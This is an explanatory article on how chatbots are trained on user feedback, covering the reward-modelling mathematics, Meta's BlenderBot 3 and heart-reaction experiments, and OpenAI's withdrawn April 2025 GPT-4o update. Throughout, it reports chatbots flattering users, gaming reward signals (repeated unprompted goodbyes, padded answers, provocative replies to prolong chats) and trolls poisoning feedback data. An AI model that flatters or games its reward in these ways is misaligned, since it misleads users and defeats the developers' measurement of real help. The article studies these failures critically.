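# Training AI systems on user feedback: effects on trust and safety, and whose values it captures

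## What user feedback is and how it changes a model

User feedback is any user reaction that an AI system's developer records and can use to change the system. With a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, that may be a press of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, a message telling the model that its last answer was wrong, or a return visit the next day. Companies collect these reactions in large numbers, and some use them in training, hoping that the model will give more useful answers and, more ambitiously, come to reflect what people value. How far that can work depends a good deal on how the reactions are used to change the model and whose reactions are collected.

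### How a chatbot gets its behaviour

A large language model produces text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. In pre-training, developers run it over a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts well. The resulting model writes fluently and holds a lot of knowledge, but it only continues text. It may follow a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper, instead of answering it.

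Supervised fine-tuning fixes most of that. Developers collect prompts with good responses, written by people or by existing models, and train the model to imitate them. This method needs a good response for every prompt, and writing one is much harder than telling a good response from a bad one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives this as a core reason why the next stage works so well.

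In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Any score used this way is called a reward signal. If the score comes from people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A commercial chatbot may be trained on several reward signals at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing an update to ChatGPT, says its reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave), and whether users like them. OpenAI also sets the relative weight of each signal, so how much user approval influences the model depends on the weight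 the company gives it.

Human judgement as a whole may be playing a smaller part in training. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the documentation of six model families from five companies and found developers relying more and more on data that models generate. They prompt a model with a list of written objectives and use its responses where they once used people's ratings. Lambert says the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

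### Kinds of feedback, and who gives it

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user gives deliberately, such as a thumbs-down, a heart or a report. Its meaning is fairly clear, but it contains little detail. The developer cannot tell from a thumbs-down whether the answer was false, rude or just too long. Implicit feedback is a reaction that the developer infers from behaviour, such as continuing the conversation or returning the next day. Every user supplies it without effort, but it is easy to misread. A long conversation may mean that the user was fascinated or that the model needed many attempts. A typed correction is a message telling the model what was wrong with its last answer. It includes the reason for the user's judgement, but the developer first has to find it among all the other messages.

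Implicit feedback is the older method. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 22 articles from 2014 to 2019 and found few that asked people for feedback directly, because asking was slow and expensive. Researchers instead used indirect signals such as the sentiment or length of a person's reply. In the later work covered by the review, explicit comparisons between model outputs had become common. Now that chatbots have a mass audience, companies can also collect comparisons from customers as they use the product. ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers and asked which they preferred, though Lambert received two so similar in content that choosing between them could hardly have provided much information. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures for each request, and Midjourney fine-tunes its models on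 which one the user picks.

Who gives the feedback matters as much as its form. An annotator is someone the developer pays to judge answers according to its instructions, which can be intricate, with many corner cases and priorities. The work is expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about half a million dollars, with data arriving in weekly batches over some six weeks, as a small one. Annotators know what the developer wants, but they have no stake in the answer and won't find out whether the advice worked. Almost all the studies that Kirk and colleagues reviewed used crowdworkers of this sort, and at least 13 of the studies used their own authors for some tasks. Less is public about the people behind commercial models. Chalkidis found little information on how companies select and train annotators, and often no clear account of who had chosen the objectives.

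Unlike an annotator, a user knows what the question was for and sometimes learns how things turned out. But users have read no instructions, and they often ask because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to check the reply. They are also judging replies addressed to themselves. In a question inspired by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, Lambert asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since this risks rewarding flattery. A developer can split these two roles between annotators, but not when it collects feedback from users.

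The remaining source is public input, meaning judgements from a group recruited to represent a population, whether or not its members use the system. Organisers usually ask such a panel about rules or types of case, since its members have no conversations of their own to rate. A panel can include people whom the other methods miss. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, give the example of a doctor who uses a model to take clinical notes. The notes matter a great deal to the patient, who has no way to rate them.

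### Turning judgements into a score

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model tries, and there are far more answers than people could read. So developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would judge an answer, and use its scores to train the first model.

For comparisons the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and the formula turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

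P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the gap is 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the reward model predicts that a person will pick A about 73 times in 100. A gap of 0 gives 50 in 100, and a gap of 3 gives about 95. In training, developers start from the choices people made and adjust the scores until the predictions fit. If someone picks A, the scores move slightly further apart. If someone picks B, they move closer together, and the correction is nearly three times as large because the prediction was further off (0.73 against 0.27).

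The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. The reward model therefore learns which answer people preferred, but not whether either was good. Lambert points out that the winning answer in the data is often just the least bad on offer, and Kirk and colleagues note that most studies gave raters no way to reject both. The formula also can't distinguish disagreement between people from uncertainty within each person. A score gap of 1 could mean that 100 people each choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, or that 73 always choose it and 27 always choose the other.

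A thumbs-up has no rival answer to compare it with. Here a developer can train a classifier, a model that predicts the chance of a thumbs-up for a given prompt and answer:

P(thumbs-up) = σ(s(prompt, answer))

The developer collects rated answers, labels each one 1 for thumbs-up or 0 for thumbs-down, and trains a classifier by adjusting s until the predicted chances of a thumbs-up match the labels. The predicted chance then serves as the reward. If the classifier gives 0.9 to a reply that praises a user's poem and 0.6 to one that points out the weak second verse, reinforcement learning on that signal alone will shift the model towards praise.

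Single reactions are harder to interpret than comparisons, because a comparison holds the person and the question fixed. A cheerful person with an easy question may press thumbs-up on nearly anything. Some of this variation cancels out, because only differences between answers to the same prompt affect the training. The effect of who chooses to rate does not cancel out, because the classifier learns the reactions of people who rate and the developer then applies it to everyone. Some methods skip the separate classifier. Lambert mentions Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can train the chatbot directly on single up-or-down labels.

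### The penalty for drifting, and how scores go wrong

A reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those that people judged. Push the chatbot hard enough towards high scores and it may find strange answers that score well and that no one would like. The standard recipe, as Kirk and colleagues describe it, therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point, which goes by the name of the Kullback-Leibler or KL penalty. In its common form training maximises, on average,

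r(answer) − β × log(p_new(answer) / p_start(answer))

where p_start is the probability that the model gave to the answer before reinforcement learning, p_new is the probability it gives now, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has gone from 2% to 20%, the ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm about 2.3. With β at 0.1, the answer loses 0.23 points.

The choice of β affects how much the trained model reflects minority preferences. If training reaches the optimum of this formula, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). Take the two answers from before, with a gap of 1, and suppose that the starting model gave them equally often. With β at 1, the trained model gives A 73% of the time, which happens to match the split among the people. With β at 0.1, it gives A about 22,000 times for every B, so it almost always gives the answer that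 a moderate majority preferred. Real training stops short of the optimum, so these numbers are idealised, but a weaker penalty still leaves less room for what the minority liked.

The penalty also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. It limits how far the model moves, and within that limit the score sets the direction. Reward hacking means raising the score in a way that does not serve the purpose the score was meant to measure. For example, Lambert lists a bias towards wordy answers among the known flaws of preference data, and a model trained on such data can raise its score by padding its answers.

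Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Lambert considers it harder to deal with than wordiness, because it reflects something in people themselves that labelling instructions seldom cover. Winning a thumbs-up through flattery is also reward hacking if the company meant the score to measure help, but not if it only wanted to please its customers, since the model is then doing what it was trained to do.

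### Three routes from feedback to model

Feedback changes a model most forcefully when developers use it as a reward signal. It then shapes a very large number of small updates, which no one reviews individually. OpenAI used feedback this way when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in the spring of 2025.

Feedback can also decide whether a company releases a finished version. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users one of two or more versions and measures their reactions. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users once a candidate has passed its safety checks, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Here the ratings help the company choose among existing versions but don't change the model itself. Lambert notes that whether user preferences are used for training or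 only for evaluation varies by application. This distinction matters less than it seems to, because a company that repeatedly releases the version users like best is still selecting for approval, even though a single test between two versions conveys very little information. Such a company could truthfully say that it doesn't train on ratings, even though they influence what it releases.

Feedback can also serve as evidence for rewriting the developer's written rules. Staff read complaints, conclude that a rule was bad, and change the text. The new text then reaches the model through the annotators' instructions, or through another model that judges answers against it. Anthropic used the second method with its constitution, a written set of principles that its model is trained to follow. As Kirk and colleagues describe, people defined the principles and AI feedback applied them during training.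 Rewriting the rules is the slowest route, and the only one where somebody has to put into words what the feedback means. It is also the route where ordinary users' reactions have had the least demonstrated effect. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said only that it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour.

### Approval, welfare and the values of a society

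All three routes start from approval (what users react well to). Approval can differ from welfare (what is good for those users), and both can differ from societal values (what the wider society would endorse).

A user who asks a chatbot whether to put their savings into a friend's business may give a warning a thumbs-down, even if it does them a great deal of good. A landlord might ask for a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving early. The landlord approves of the letter and may even benefit if it works, but a society with tenancy laws would not endorse it, and the tenant never used the chatbot. Better measurement of what users want would help in the first case, at least if the developer waited long enough to ask, but not in the second. Ziems and colleagues call people in the tenant's position indirect stakeholders, and concede that there is no formula for deciding which of them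 to put first.

Kirk and colleagues found two motives in research on feedback, steering models towards text that is desirable for society and simply getting better output. They found no sharp boundary between the two, and little discussion of whether people agree on what "high-quality" means. Chalkidis calls "value" a "weasel word", often used to present narrow customer-service goals as universal human values. That seems a fair warning about vocabulary, although a goal such as avoiding harmful answers goes beyond customer service.

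Trust and trustworthiness differ in a similar way. People trust a system when they rely on it, and the system is trustworthy if that reliance is justified. Researchers can measure trust by asking people or by watching whether they follow the system's advice, but to measure trustworthiness they have to check the advice itself. Trust can change independently of trustworthiness because people's impressions also depend on things unrelated to accuracy. For example, Lambert observes that users may think a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying, is less intelligent if it answers too fast. Similarly, a model that learns to flatter could gain trust while becoming less trustworthy, and one that learns to express uncertainty could lose trust it deserves.

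### Which companies train on users' chats, and what users can choose

In *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, James (2026) reported in September that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI all collect users' conversations to improve their responses. Their terms differ mainly in what users have to do to keep their conversations from being used this way.

OpenAI may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Microsoft lets signed-in Copilot users exclude their future conversations from training. Grok users can also opt out, but its developer, xAI (2025), warned that in some regions outside the EU and the UK, people who use it without logging in cannot. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Gemini chats help train the company's models while a setting called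 Keep activity is on.

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company uses consumers' chats to improve Claude if they allow it, and may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide, after which they had to choose a setting to keep using Claude. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, switching the setting off later does not remove a user's data from models that have already been trained.

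Pressing a feedback button often overrides a user's choice to keep chats out of training. When a ChatGPT user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around it. The social network X has the same exception for Grok. A Gemini user who has turned Keep activity off and then sends feedback also sends Google the last 24 hours of chats. Human reviewers read such material, and Google keeps it for up to three years. Anthropic stores the entire rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it, but detaches it from the user's identity before using it. Microsoft's current privacy page for Copilot does not mention ratings, but an earlier announcement, *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, said that Microsoft's models could learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in aggregate.

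OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in, and xAI does not train on its business customers' data. The user data these companies train on therefore comes largely from private individuals who left a setting on, agreed to training, or felt strongly enough about an answer to rate it.

Meta offers users the least visible choice over training. It lists people's interactions with its AI features among its sources of training data and says that labels on the data may include human ratings, but it describes no opt-out on the same page. *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (Hamburg data protection authority, 2025) reports that people could object to the use of their public posts but not to training on what they wrote to the chatbot. Meta has since revised its terms. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that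 Facebook's privacy policy of December 2025 covers people's prompts, the responses they receive and their feedback, and that Meta may use all of it to develop its AI and personalise advertising.

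## Meta's chatbots: training on user reports and heart reactions

Meta has published detailed accounts of two attempts to improve a chatbot using its users' reactions. BlenderBot 3, a research demo opened to the public in August 2022, collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and complaints from users. In 2025, researchers at the company described how they had trained Meta AI, its general-purpose assistant, to get more heart reactions. Both attempts increased users' approval, but users' reactions were a poor guide to safety in each case.

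### BlenderBot 3 and its trolls

BlenderBot 3's main purpose was to collect data, though it could also search the web and remember facts about the person it was talking to. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *BlenderBot 3* that conversations with paid crowdworkers may not reflect what real users care about, and that a public chatbot would avoid this problem. Adults in the United States could use it if they agreed that Meta might release their conversations for research. Every reply had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. Users who pressed thumbs-down chose a reason (off topic, nonsensical, rude, spam or other). The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

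Meyer (2022) reported in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* that within days the bot was producing offensive replies, some of them antisemitic. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, defended the demo in a note added to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She wrote that a quarter of participants had given feedback and that users had flagged only 0.11% of replies as inappropriate.

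A public demo also attracts people who want a bot to misbehave and may reward it when it does. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways of filtering out such trolls. They divided messages that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe among simulated users, and made half of those users trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A safety classifier trained on everyone's labels got 31% of test messages wrong, compared with 4% when all the users were honest.

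Their best filter trained classifiers on part of the data and used them to predict the labels in the rest. It removed all data from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often, then removed the remaining labels that disagreed. This reduced the error to 12%. Removing exactly the false labels, which only the researchers could identify, would have reduced it to 8%. Ju and colleagues also tried a related method on 527 real messages from the demo, and considering a user's whole record instead of each message alone helped there too.

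No filter helped against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who write only subtly worded unsafe messages and label them all safe. The error was 21% without a filter and 28% with the filter that otherwise worked best, perhaps because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of that kind. The approach also treats disagreement as a sign of bad faith. Even when every user was honest, the filter discarded some good labels and raised the error from 4% to 5%. Labels in that test had a right answer, but in real use someone who sincerely finds a joke harmless when most people find it offensive would look much like a troll.

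Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, used the demo's data to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Of the 227,637 conversations they analysed, they classed about 60,000 as adversarial because a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages in each. Publicity partly shaped the audience. After the launch, many people wanted to discuss divisive politics or Meta and its chief executive, topics that had been much rarer in a small trial before the press coverage.

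Crowdworkers then checked samples of the feedback. They rated as good 90% of the replies users had liked, against 82.5% of those with no reaction, so a thumbs-up was some evidence of quality. But they also rated as good 46% of the replies users had reported as inappropriate, and 53% of those reported as nonsensical. Users also left many inappropriate messages unreported. Crowdworkers judged 1.1% of the bot's messages inappropriate, roughly ten times the share users had flagged, which makes Pineau's low figure much less reassuring.

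A reward model trained on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users matched crowdworkers' judgments on the test 80.7% of the time. A model trained on about 23,000 crowdworker labels matched them 88.8% of the time, and adding filtered user feedback to those labels raised this only to 89.2%. The comparison favours training on crowdworker labels, since crowdworkers also supplied the test judgments.

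Xu and colleagues labeled the bot's old replies as good or bad, using a reward model built from both kinds of feedback and existing safety data. They trained the bot to imitate the good replies and avoid the bad ones. After three rounds, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of replies as good, up from 85.3%. Users of the public demo gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of replies, compared with 2.12%, and a thumbs-down to 1.40%, compared with 1.63%.

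In experiments with a smaller version of the bot, this training raised the quality score but left safety about the same. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Xu and colleagues suspected that some of the replies labelled good were unsafe, and that safety was only one of many things affecting the score. Safety improved when they showed the bot what to do. They added examples of it changing the subject in contexts where it had given unsafe replies, and trained it not to change the subject in harmless conversations. The share of safe replies in hostile conversations rose to 99.6%, with no loss in the quality score.

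Users' conversations showed where the bot failed, but Meta's researchers decided what it should do instead. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) used BlenderBot 3 to illustrate a report, updated over time, that documents such decisions. The report would include how often a company retrains the system, which outputs would lead the company to take it offline, and who has a veto.

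### Learning from what users do next

More than two-thirds of BlenderBot 3's users never pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but nearly all of them typed something. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tried to learn from those messages. They trained classifiers on the released conversations to predict whether a user would answer a given reply, whether the answer would be long, and whether it would sound happy. A small version of BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies at each turn, and a classifier selected one. The bot stayed the same, so any change in behaviour came from the selection.

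Choosing the reply most likely to get an answer raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Crowdworkers liked the results no better than the original bot's replies. Provoking people is one way to keep them talking. Choosing the reply most likely to get a joyful answer of at least five words had the opposite effect. Controversial replies fell to 8.5% and unfriendly ones to 6%, and crowdworkers preferred the new replies by a margin of 9.5 percentage points. (GPT-3.5 did the counting of controversial and unfriendly replies, and agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time.)

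Selecting for long answers, of 20 words or more, produced the replies that crowdworkers liked best, by 12 points, but 12.5% of those replies were unfriendly. Anyone who looked only at approval would have chosen this signal. Selecting for joy slightly raised the share of insincere replies, from 20% to 22.5%, and Pang and colleagues warn that avoiding controversy could mean avoiding serious subjects such as injustice.

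*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this kind of selection brings people back. The researchers worked at or with Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Their reward models predicted whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would ask for a different reply. For each response, the chatbot drafted four replies and sent the one that scored best.

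Selecting replies for continuation made conversations 23.6% longer and increased the share of users who came back on the thirtieth day (30-day retention) by 12.1%. Selecting replies that users would not ask to replace made conversations only 3.6% longer but increased 30-day retention by 24.7%. A reward model for both increased retention by 30.3%. The replies that kept people typing evidently differed somewhat from those that brought them back. Retention is therefore a better sign of satisfaction than conversation length, though users may still return either because the app helps them or because they struggle to put it down.

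### Why hearts, and how Meta trained on them

Return visits were also Meta's reason for choosing hearts. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, wanted a reaction that was frequent enough to train on, easy to interpret, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They call the heart an implicit signal, although a user has to press and hold a message to select it. To compare hearts with thumbs, they checked how new Meta AI users' reactions on their first day related to whether they were still active between days 8 and 14, adjusting for factors such as the number of prompts that first day.

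When the share of replies that earned a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user stayed were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. An 8% increase in the odds is modest, equivalent to going from 40% of users staying to about 42%.

This is a weak reason for training on hearts. People who already enjoy the chatbot probably give more hearts and also return more often, so getting more hearts from everyone might not make anyone more likely to return. The scale is also a problem, because users give hearts to only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages. An increase of 10 percentage points would be a hundredfold rise, whereas the largest increase Han and colleagues later achieved was 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, the same relationship would imply that this increase improved the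 odds of their staying by only about 0.02%.

Han and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict hearts. They assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label for whether the reply had received a heart. They raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%. At the natural rate of about 0.1%, a model would have few positive examples to learn from and could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. Collecting 100,000 hearts at that rate takes about 100 million messages.

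The other 900,000 examples are replies that received no heart. Most of them are presumably not bad. A user who asks how long to boil an egg and leaves satisfied without reacting produces the same data as one who gives up in disgust. The heart model can only learn what distinguishes hearted replies from this mixture of good and bad ones.

A heart also rates one answer, with no second answer for comparison. Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair, and trained a reward model on the single labels. It was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than a model trained on the pairs, so the format seems workable. But the labels came from deliberate comparisons of two answers, so the experiment could not test the effect of cheerful users or users who don't react.

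On 5,000 later conversations, the heart model scored a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also ran it on ten earlier candidate versions of the chatbot, using the same 10,000 prompts for each, and compared the average scores with how much each version had changed the rate of hearts in Meta's A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, so Meta could predict whether users would give a version more hearts before releasing it. Han and colleagues suggest blocking versions that would get fewer, provided that the company also checks helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

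That correlation comes from versions not trained to score well on the heart model, so it is only weak evidence that reward hacking won't occur once models are trained to raise that score.

For the training itself, Han and colleagues combined three reward models:

- A helpfulness model predicted which of two answers annotators would prefer.
- A safety model, trained on expert annotators' judgements of harmful replies, scored how safe an answer was.
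- The heart model predicted whether a user would give the reply a heart.

Each model scored replies to its own set of prompts. The safety model's prompts were designed to provoke harmful answers, while the heart model's came from ordinary users. For each prompt the chatbot wrote four replies, and training moved it towards the one that scored best, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one.

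### What the extra hearts cost

Meta then ran a live test in which each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The table combines the results with Han and colleagues' other measurements of the same three versions.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
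| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in hearts is far too large to be due to chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to almost 19%. The calculation treats every prompt as an independent trial, but some people give hearts freely and send many prompts, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

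Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because a score learned from comparisons has no natural zero. Putting the gaps between average scores into the Bradley-Terry formula is more informative. If the averages are on that formula's scale, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56 times in 100. For the moderate version, it would be about 52. By this measure, the aggressive version is noticeably but not drastically less helpful.

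Safety also got worse, by about 13 or 14 extra violations per thousand test prompts. Tripling the weight on hearts made no further difference. Han and colleagues say in their introduction that the method maintains helpfulness and safety. Their own figures are less favorable than that, although they discuss the trade-offs later in the paper.

The change users noticed was most likely in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where users had also given the most hearts in the training data. The reward was therefore learned largely from people bonding with a chatbot, but it shaped the version given to everyone in that part of the test, including people who wanted help with practical tasks such as spreadsheets.

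It is unclear whether the people who wanted support were better off, because the heart model can predict which reply will please more people but not which one will help. In one example, a user says they are having a bad day. The baseline reply offers sympathy and ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The reply with the higher heart score leaves out that question, adds that tough times are temporary, and offers a list of resources. Some people would find that more useful, and others would feel brushed off.

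### The farewell hack

The heart-trained versions also said goodbye more often, whether or not the user was leaving. Users often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The heart model learned this pattern, and training passed it on to the chatbots. In one case, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by thanking them for the chat and wishing them a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version said goodbye after each message. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

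Per million replies, the aggressive version would receive about 280 more hearts than the baseline (1,280 against 1,000), and its replies would include "bye" about 20,800 more times (28,000 against 7,200). That is about 74 extra farewells for each extra heart. Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking in the moderate version, because it didn't repeat its farewells turn after turn. But it would add about 12,800 farewells for 97 extra hearts, or 132 per heart, which is a worse ratio than the aggressive version's.

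The farewells can't account for many of those hearts, either. If a reply with "bye" gets a heart 0.2% of the time instead of 0.1%, 20,800 additional farewells would bring in about 21 additional hearts, out of 280. Even this is probably too high, since it assumes that people like a goodbye in the middle of a conversation as much as one at the end. The warmer tone presumably accounts for most of the gain. The end of a pleasant conversation prompted people to give hearts, and the word "bye" tended to appear there too.

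This makes the hack a plain mistake that does nothing for the user and almost nothing for a company that wants hearts. Han and colleagues limited the damage by keeping the weight on hearts low. They also propose a stricter rule, under which a reply's heart score would count only if its helpfulness score was high. That should stop a chatbot from saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello. It would do less to prevent flattery, which annotators may also find helpful.

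### Refusals and facts

The heart model tended to give low scores to refusals, including appropriate ones. People seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when it is justified. Han and colleagues tried removing unsafe examples from the training data with a simple safety classifier, but this made little difference. That would make sense if the main problem was a lack of hearts for good refusals, since removing unsafe examples doesn't add any hearts. They left the data mostly unchanged and relied on the safety model to offset the low scores for refusals.

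In effect, they used annotators' judgements to correct a bias in users' reactions. They generally found that hearts correlated negatively with safety and positively with helpfulness. The person asking for something harmful decides whether to give the heart, and anyone who might get hurt has no way to give feedback.

The heart model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. Users gave hearts to factual answers that they perceived as correct, but someone asking when a medieval king died can't tell a confident wrong date from the right one. Han and colleagues concluded that the heart model was likely to be useful only for improving tone or style.

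Han and colleagues write that the real aim is to give people "utility, delight, and trust", but a heart is mostly evidence of delight. Because the live test counted hearts, it can't show whether the warmer versions gained trust they hadn't earned. The researchers name trust as a signal to explore in future.

### Users against annotators

Han and colleagues make a serious argument for using these reactions anyway. Annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, so training on their judgements teaches a chatbot the researchers' idea of a good answer. Users have different goals, circumstances and values, and there are far more of them than any company could hire as annotators. If a chatbot is meant to serve its users, their reactions should have some influence on its training.

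The results support part of this. The baseline had already been trained on annotators' preferences, yet hearts still rose by 28%. Users evidently liked something that the annotators' scores had missed, and the heart model captured it well enough to predict how users would react to new versions. For tone, asking users seems better than asking annotators who follow guidelines.

The larger claim, that training on hearts aligns a chatbot with what its users want, goes well beyond the evidence. Users heart only about one message in a thousand, mostly messages of certain kinds. Hearts are a poor measure of whether an answer was true, and they count against proper refusals. Han and colleagues could safely train on them only because two other reward models, both built on annotators' judgements, constrained the chatbot's behaviour.

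A defender of user feedback could object that the drop in helpfulness is only the annotators' opinion, and that there is no reason to prefer it to the users'. There may be no good answer to this on matters of taste, and a user who wants exclamation marks should perhaps have them. The objection is much weaker for false statements, because annotators can look up the facts, and for harm to other people, where the user's approval is irrelevant. It doesn't justify the farewells, which hardly any users or annotators seem to have wanted.

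Another team at Meta relied more on annotators than on users. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They built models to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user would continue within ten minutes. They found these signals noisy even after extensive filtering, so they made annotators' comparisons the main reward. They used only the predictions of continuation and thumbs-up, to help choose training examples, and they call the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question. They also filtered out annotators' comparisons between replies that differed too much in length or number of emoji, so that the reward model would not rely on those features.

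Nie and colleagues still aimed for engagement after going back to annotators. They had annotators rank replies by how engaging they were, and tested each new version by how much it increased people's use of the characters. Seven of the eight versions they released to the public did better than the comparison model, by up to 8.8% on a measure of the breadth of engagement and 19.4% on a measure of its depth. An annotator who picks the more engaging reply is guessing what users will respond to, which may be a cleaner signal than a heart reaction but is no closer to a judgement about what is good for users.

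## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Meta compared its chatbots trained on heart reactions with a baseline on helpfulness and safety, so it could see where the training had made them worse. When OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, its release tests did not measure sycophancy. It made the new version the default in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week, and withdrew it within days.

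### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising them absurdly. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, Altman said on Tuesday afternoon that all free users had the old version back and that paying users should have it later that day.

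Some of the replies were comical. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, mentions a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". A Wall Street Journal report, which the newspaper To Vima carried in February 2026, describes another user who asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. The model answered that they might be "closer to that than you realize".

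Both users were probably baiting the chatbot. The same tendency is more dangerous when the user is sincere. In its fuller account, published on 2 May, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A person who writes in a rage about a colleague and asks whether to resign that night may well give a thumbs-up to a reply of yes.

### How the update may have tipped the balance

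The April update added users' thumbs ratings as a reward signal, changed how the model used memory (information from a user's earlier conversations), and brought in more recent data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan, and the model can reply frankly or with flattery. The primary signal scores the frank reply 0.3 higher. Three changes each shift the balance towards flattery by 0.12. With any one of them, the frank reply still leads by 0.18, but with all three the flattering reply leads by 0.06. Under the idealised formula from the first section, with β at 0.1 and a starting model that gives both replies equally often, the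 original model would give about 20 frank replies for every flattering one. After any single change it would still give about six. After all three, it would flatter nearly twice as often as it was frank. (This is a simplification, since memory affects what the model sees as well as how training scores it.)

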